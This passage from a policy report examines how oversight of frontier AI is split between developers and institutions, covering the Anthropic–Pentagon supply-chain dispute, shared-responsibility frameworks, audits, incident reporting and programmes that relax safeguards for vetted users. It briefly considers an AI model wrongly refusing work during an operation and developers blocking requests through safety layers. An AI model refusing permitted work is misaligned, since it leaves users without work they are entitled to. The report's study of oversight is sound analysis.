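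The department's worry about new versions is more reasonable. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit majority stressed that Anthropic shapes each version through training, and that the department can't keep using an old one forever. The two courts' descriptions are compatible, because Anthropic decides what goes into a new version and the department decides whether to install it.

The department's protection therefore depends on its tests, which could miss a rare fault just as a hospital's 300-case pilot could. A wrongful refusal during a military operation could do much more harm than a missing draft on a ward. But any supplier's model carries these risks, so they do not justify singling out Anthropic.

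### How two courts reached opposite results

Congress defined "supply chain risk" differently in the two laws. That explains much of the disagreement between the courts, although they also read Hegseth's motives differently.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of title 10, on defence systems | Section 4713 of title 41, from a 2018 act |
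| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Whether a bad motive is necessary | Yes | No |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Alternatives | The department showed no sign of having considered any | It could make a clean break without examining every use |
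| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

Judge Lin relied on what officials wrote at the time to assess motive. Michael stated in his memorandum that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and Hegseth attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology in his announcement. The appeal judges relied on the sequence of events. In the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), they point out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation, and that the department acted only when the negotiations failed. The timing fits both retaliation for Anthropic's speech and a response to the failed negotiations, because Amodei's final refusal was also a public statement.

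The dissenting appeal judge, Karen Henderson, thought that "manipulate" must mean something subversive and deceptive when it follows words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had announced its restrictions openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority, for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology industry's trade association, CCIA, objects that contractors no longer know what might count as a risk, though the association's members have an interest in a narrow definition.

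Henderson's warning matters for oversight generally because almost every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If a refusal that the developer has disclosed can count as manipulation, a government customer can treat a safety feature as a security threat. The majority would presumably answer that the Secretary must still show that the risk is significant and that milder measures are not reasonably available.

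On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In August Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal against Judge Lin's decision too.

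### OpenAI's agreement and the standard contract clause

OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement included what Amodei called a "safety layer" in an internal memorandum that the press obtained. He dismissed the layer as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about it. Amodei had just lost the department's business to OpenAI, so his opinion is weak evidence of what the agreement achieves.

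A safety layer could give a developer more control than Anthropic had, or less, depending on who runs it. If OpenAI's staff could see the alerts and block requests, OpenAI could enforce a limit that Anthropic could only write into a contract. If the department ran the layer and could switch it off, OpenAI would depend on the department's good faith, as Anthropic did. The power to block requests would also let OpenAI interrupt an operation, which the department said it feared from Anthropic. On the D.C. Circuit majority's reading, that power might qualify as a supply chain risk if the department later fell out with OpenAI.

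The General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, tried to settle the question with a standard clause. Its March 2026 draft would have given the government a licence to use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose", but the agency pulled back from that wording in a June revision. Under a clause like the March draft, an intermediary such as a health-record vendor selling its discharge tool to a veterans' hospital would be promising the government uses that the developer's usage policy might forbid. If the policy did forbid them, the vendor would have to break one of its two contracts or persuade the developer to change the policy.

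### Bargaining power

Anthropic has kept its two limits, and the department has been replacing Claude. The government technology news site MeriTalk reported that Michael said in June the replacement was about two-thirds complete, with OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini going onto classified networks. Both courts accepted that the department may choose its suppliers. Anthropic's refusal therefore changed which models the military uses, but may have had little effect on what it uses them for. The refusal would have more effect if the other developers insisted on the same limits. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but only in a personal capacity.

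The refusal was also expensive, and a smaller developer might have given in. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about the consequences. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which was not involved in the dispute over weapons.

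Anthropic also had some bargaining power, because the government still wanted its best model. In April, while the department was defending the designation in court, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos. Judge Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. A developer with an ordinary model would have had much less protection from a hostile customer.

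Unlike the department, hospitals and banks can't threaten to compel a developer to supply them, label it a security risk or order other companies to drop it. If a hospital decides that its own checks on the discharge tool are good enough without Anthropic's rule that a qualified person must review high-risk recommendations, it can ask for an exception or buy another product. Even CommonSpirit, with 150 hospitals, could not get the contract terms it wanted from a vendor and had to walk away.

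The department wanted the developer to interfere less, whereas hospitals and banks usually want the developer to do more, such as sharing test results, giving notice of new versions and helping to investigate errors. The dispute also provides no evidence on whether two overseers catch more faults than one, because the two sides argued about permitted uses and neither court compared the results of Anthropic's tests with the department's.

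The dispute shows how a quarrel between two large organisations can interrupt a service for others. On 3 March the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access to Claude for Government. A veterans' hospital that used the service to write discharge summaries would have had to find a replacement or go back to writing them by hand. Banks were at risk too, because Hegseth's order was not limited to military work. As written, it barred a bank with a contract to serve a military base from using Claude to summarise loan applications. The government later conceded that no law had authorised that part of the order.

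## Ways of connecting the two sides, and the evidence for them

Too little contact between a hospital and a model developer will cause problems more often than disputes over how the hospital may use the model, which will be rare. Each may assume the other has made a check, or one may find a fault and never tell the other. Several arrangements could help, and most come from cloud computing, aviation or medical devices. Most of the evidence comes from those fields too, and applying it to frontier models is an assumption.

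### Writing down who owns each duty

Cloud companies publish "shared responsibility models", which list which security tasks belong to the provider and which to the customer. Roughly, the provider protects the data centres and underlying software, and the customer protects its own accounts and settings. The lists are meant to close oversight gaps. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Is a misunderstanding of shared responsibility leaving gaps in your cloud security?* (2025) says these gaps can arise when duties overlap and each side assumes the other is acting.

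CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) extends the idea to AI. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is an industry group, and CoSAI's (2026) announcement names Anthropic, Meta, Cisco and IBM among the contributors. The framework divides an AI system into five layers and aims for exactly one accountable party for each component. Applied to the discharge-summary tool, it looks like this:

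| Layer | What it includes | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Staff training, rules for use, legal compliance | Hospital |
| Information | Patient data and training data | Hospital for its records; developer for the training data |
| Application | Instructions to the model, choice of notes, safety features | Vendor |
| Platform | Servers and the software that runs the model | Cloud host; developer for the model's safety systems |
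| Model | Training, testing and documentation | Developer |

This would help in the case of the vendor that passed only the last five days of notes to the model. For finished products, CoSAI makes the company that built the application accountable for the documents it retrieves, so the vendor would be accountable for that choice and have a reason to test the tool on long stays. Accountability for the penicillin allergy in the wrong patient's record is less clear. CoSAI makes the customer accountable for data that users enter, but a nurse typed in the allergy and the tool then retrieved it, so the hospital and the vendor would still have to agree on who checks for such errors.

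CoSAI does not always follow its own rule, since its list of evidence names two accountable parties for three of the five layers. It also cites the 2011 US guidance on model risk as a duty for banks to assign, although regulators had replaced that guidance more than five weeks earlier with a version that excludes generative AI. More importantly, CoSAI leaves the consequences for an owner who does nothing to law and contracts, and gives no figures on whether organisations that adopt such a framework have fewer incidents.

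#### Whether owners do what they are assigned

Experience in cloud security suggests that assigning a duty to someone does not ensure that they carry it out. Snowflake, which stores companies' data, left customers to turn on multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. In 2024 hackers used stolen passwords to target the accounts of customers who had not done so. CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks* reports that nobody had broken into Snowflake itself, and that some of the stolen credentials were several years old.

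Snowflake then took over the job and at first planned to block password-only sign-ins by November 2025. Its *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* schedules the final stage for August to October 2026, more than two years after the attacks. Moving a duty to the provider can evidently be slow when customers have built their systems around the old arrangement.

Safe default settings have a better record than assigned duties, though a mixed one. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024), which draws on data from the security company's customers, found that the share of Azure storage containers open to the public fell from 5% to 2.6% in a year, during which Microsoft began blocking public access on new accounts. Amazon made a similar change in April 2023, but the public share of its storage stayed at about 1.5%. The comparison is clearer for Amazon's servers, where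 42% of those launched in the previous two weeks enforced a protection against credential theft, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. Amazon had made the protection easier to apply by default, but customers had also become more aware of the problem.

For the discharge tool, this favours having the vendor switch on safety features before delivery, such as a medication list beside the draft and an alert when the model changes, because forty hospitals are unlikely to all do it themselves. Default settings cannot test the tool on a hospital's own patients, so local validation still needs a named owner.

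CoSAI wants each responsibility to have a single owner, partly to prevent overlaps, but that owner can still arrange a separate check for the worst faults. For example, the vendor could be accountable for insulin doses and still be required to pay hospital pharmacists to test them independently.

### Assessing a tool once and checking it locally

NHS organisations had both required safety cases for only 17% of their digital tools. The researchers who found this propose combining central assessment with local risk management, according to BMJ Group. They also want the NHS to share standard lists of deployment hazards, and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English health and care providers, to enforce the standards.

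Central review could greatly reduce the total work. Suppose forty hospitals use the discharge tool, the vendor changes models five times a year, and a full local review takes five working days. That comes to 1,000 days of work a year. If a central team spent 30 days on each version and each hospital spent one day on local risks, the total would be 350 days. Each hospital's share would fall from 25 days a year to five, which a trust with one or two safety officers might manage.

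The QRISK2 case is a good argument for central assessment, because one central test could have protected patients at every practice that used SystmOne. No comparable trial shows that shared safety cases catch more faults in AI tools.

As with a vendor's hazard log, if the central list omits a hazard, all forty hospitals could miss it. Hospitals could reduce this risk by listing their own hazards before reading the central list, then reporting any it lacks. This would take up part of the day saved, but without this step the local review would add little.

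#### The laboratories that American hospitals nearly had

In the United States, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) planned a national network of laboratories to do the central testing. CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* describes them as independent evaluators that CHAI would certify. CHAI certified the first laboratory after a 16-month effort, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*. That laboratory combined software from the company BeeKeeperAI with data from medical schools at Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. It could test a model on nationally representative data but could not validate it locally for a hospital.

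CHAI has since dropped the network. Its chief executive, Brian Anderson, now calls the concept a mistake, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. The plan had political opponents from early on. Fox's *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs* reports that four Republican members of Congress asked the health department to withdraw its support. Jim O'Neill later called CHAI a potential "cartel" that could pressure startups to join, while he was the department's deputy secretary, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*.

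O'Neill's worry has some basis. Microsoft backed CHAI, and CHAI's founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo and Stanford, pledged it $1.25 million. Some startups agreed to share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. A body funded this way might favour tests that its backers' products pass easily, or that small competitors can't afford. These ties are a conflict of interest, though they don't show that anyone influenced a result. Public funding, or a levy on every vendor, would weaken the objection but would need the government support that CHAI lost.

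For a hospital, the loss of local context matters more. The original Epic sepsis model worked much better at some hospitals than at others in the same network, so a single national performance figure would have been of little use to each of them. But a competent laboratory could have found the model's main flaw, its reliance on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, before hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Laboratories are better suited to finding faults in the product than to predicting how well it will work on a particular ward.

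By Becker's count, CHAI had certified only two laboratories, so the plan's failure is evidence about funding and politics but almost none about whether central testing works. Hospitals still need help with testing. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, reports that 93% of health systems use AI, but fewer than half have a dedicated data environment for testing it.

Fierce Healthcare describes a fragmented market of private certifiers in place of the network. States are also setting up "sandboxes", where companies can test products under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Hughes (2026), in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, reports that Anderson sees the lack of proof that tools work as a bigger obstacle than policy. A sandbox could supply some of that proof if the state required companies to publish their results, including the bad ones.

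### Auditing the developer once for everyone

Cloud companies can't let thousands of customers inspect their data centres, so they hire an auditor whose report all the customers can read. The best-known kind is a SOC 2 report. A Type I report covers whether the company's controls were suitably designed as of a given date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often a year. Anthropic and OpenAI already provide independent reports on security.

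Wickey Wang, in Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap*, proposes an equivalent of a Type II report on how developers build and release models. Wang also wants evidence from the companies that build products on the models, the institutions that use them, and the teams in those institutions that set them up. This is one practitioner's opinion and no trial supports it, but it addresses a real information gap between developers and institutions. A hospital, for example, has no good way to confirm that a developer ran the tests in its system card, or repeated them after an update.

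Under a confidentiality agreement, an auditor could check whether the developer tested every release, whether anyone overrode a failed test, and how quickly the developer warned customers about a serious fault. This would not reveal to attackers how the filters work. But the auditor could not determine from these checks how often the hospital's drafts omit a blood thinner.

Frequent model updates further limit what an audit can show. If a developer releases a model every ten weeks, an audit covering one year includes about five versions, and another may well be out by the time the auditor finishes the report. The report can therefore support confidence in the developer's procedures but can't certify the model now in use. A hospital would need a short notice with each release, stating which tests the developer had repeated and which results had worsened.

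Readers also have to check what such a report assumes and excludes. SOC 2 auditors often assume that customers have certain controls of their own, which the report lists, and may exclude a company's suppliers from the examination. A hospital could receive a clean report from its record vendor that excluded both the cloud host and the model's developer. If no one at the hospital reads those exclusions, the hospital may assume that the audit covered both companies and leave them unchecked.

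Auditor independence has made a measurable difference in at least one other field. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants normally choose and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment that instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Auditing AI is harder than measuring pollution because people agree less on what to measure, but auditors have the same incentive to please a client who pays them.

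Health AI companies have begun to receive attestations. In August, the health accreditation body URAC accredited three companies, Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). These accreditations concern governance, as does the Joint Commission's certificate for hospitals, which Baker Donelson suggests in *AI Governance in Health Care* may be useful evidence in court. It is too early to know whether accredited companies' tools make fewer errors.

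### Reporting faults in both directions

The clearest case of a customer catching what its provider had missed comes from email security. In May 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government began using a stolen digital key to pose as legitimate users and read mailboxes hosted by Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel, describes how the State Department found them. The department's security staff had written an alert for unusual mailbox access, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert had produced false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft on 16 June.

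Microsoft had not noticed the intrusion. Over the next ten days it confirmed the hackers' access and looked for other victims, eventually finding 21 more organisations. The State Department could see only its own mailboxes, while Microsoft could search everyone's once it knew what to look for. Supporters of two-layer oversight hope that deploying institutions and AI developers will help each other find problems in the same way.

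The alert depended on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence, so an agency on an ordinary licence could not have written the same rule. The Board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs by default at no extra charge, and CIO Dive reports that Microsoft had already reversed its policy in July 2023 after lawmakers criticised it. For the discharge tool, the equivalent would be a log of which model version produced each draft, which notes the model received and what the doctor changed. A hospital that can't get this log from its vendor may notice a bad draft but will struggle to show the developer where it came from.

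Information flowed less well from Microsoft to its customers. In September 2023 Microsoft published a likely explanation of how the hackers had obtained the key. It soon realised it had no evidence for a central part of the explanation, but did not correct it until March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. In the meantime, customers had wrong information for judging whether the service was safe. A reporting scheme therefore needs a duty to correct earlier notices as well as a deadline for the first one.

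#### What aviation and medical devices achieved

Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics describe mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes the names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates them, generally does not penalise someone for an unintentional breach reported within ten days. Fatal airline accidents became much rarer over the following decades, but aircraft, training and traffic control also improved, so nobody can say how much reporting contributed.

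The protection would suit hospitals. A doctor who notices that a draft omits a blood thinner has little reason to report it, and may fear criticism for nearly signing it. A body outside the hospital, the vendor and the developer could collect reports of such near misses without giving any of the three evidence to use in a lawsuit. It could also leave out the patient's text and record only the model version, the type of fault and its severity, which would answer most privacy objections.

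Medical devices have had compulsory reporting for longer than AI tools. American hospitals must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days if a device may have caused a death, and must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. Congress imposed this duty in 1990, after government auditors found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. The scheme doesn't cover software that the law exempts from the definition of a device, so it may not cover a discharge tool.

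Reports alone also can't show how common a fault is, but registries can because they count successes too. Australia's national joint registry records nearly every hip replacement, along with any later operation to replace the implant. It identified an unusually high failure rate for one artificial hip, DePuy's ASR, years before the company recalled it worldwide in 2010. No individual surgeon could have established that rate, though the delay before the recall shows that good data doesn't ensure that anyone will act on it.

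An AI registry would need each hospital to report, for each model version, how many drafts it produced, how many it checked and how many had serious errors. The forty hospitals in the earlier example could then detect a doubling of a rare error within one release cycle, which none could do alone. Developers would also have to contribute. Partnership on AI's *Tech Industry Leaders Can Shape Responsible AI Beyond Model Deployment* argues that developers have an unusually wide view of how their models are used, but that few publish what they see. It cites Anthropic's Economic Index, which shares anonymised usage data, as one exception. Usage data would give the registry a total for calculating error rates, but hospitals would still have to provide the evidence of harm.

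### Relaxing safeguards for vetted institutions

A developer's filter can block legitimate work, such as summaries of poisoning cases, because the developer can't see who is asking or why. Under delegated access, the developer relaxes some safeguards for institutions it has vetted and that supply their own controls. Anthropic does this with Claude Mythos.

OpenAI introduced a similar programme for life-science institutions alongside GPT-5 in August 2025. It considers applicants case by case, assessing their intended use and their biosafety and security controls. The programme relaxes only the blocks that concern biological weapons, and OpenAI's usage policy still applies. In February 2026, OpenAI added Trusted Access for Cyber, under which individual security workers verify their identity and companies can apply on behalf of whole teams.

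These programmes replace part of the developer's check with the institution's, so the relaxed uses may have fewer layers of oversight than before. That is reasonable if the institution's staff can judge requests better than the developer can, and if the institution controls who uses its account. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 97% of organisations using Microsoft's Azure AI services left in place the long-lived access keys that the service creates by default. A thief who stole such a key from a vetted institution might also get access to the relaxed model. Developers could require credentials that expire quickly, which Datadog recommends for all AI services.

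Vetting happens at the start, so the developer also needs a way to learn about later misuse. It could use a system like OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which gives OpenAI only the type and severity of an alert. Claude Gov is an example of delegation without such reports.

There is little evidence on whether vetted institutions misuse models less than other customers, or catch more of the misuse that occurs. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filters, which suggests that false alarms were a problem, but it made that change for ordinary customers. If developers can make their filters accurate enough, fewer institutions will need special access.

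### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Failure it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Written allocation of duties | Oversight gaps | Weak. Snowflake's customers had a clear duty and some neglected it; safe defaults did better |
| Shared safety cases | Duplicated work and missing local reviews | Weak. QRISK2 shows what one central test could have caught, but nobody has tried this for AI tools |
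| Assurance laboratories | Hospitals' lack of data and skill for testing | Very weak. CHAI dropped the plan after certifying two |
| Third-party attestation | Information asymmetry about the developer's procedures | Moderate that an auditor's independence matters, from pollution control; weak for AI |
| Two-way incident reporting | Late warnings, and faults too rare for one hospital to detect | Moderate, from cloud security and medical devices; weak for AI |
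| Delegated access | Filters that block legitimate work | Very weak. Little is known about outcomes |
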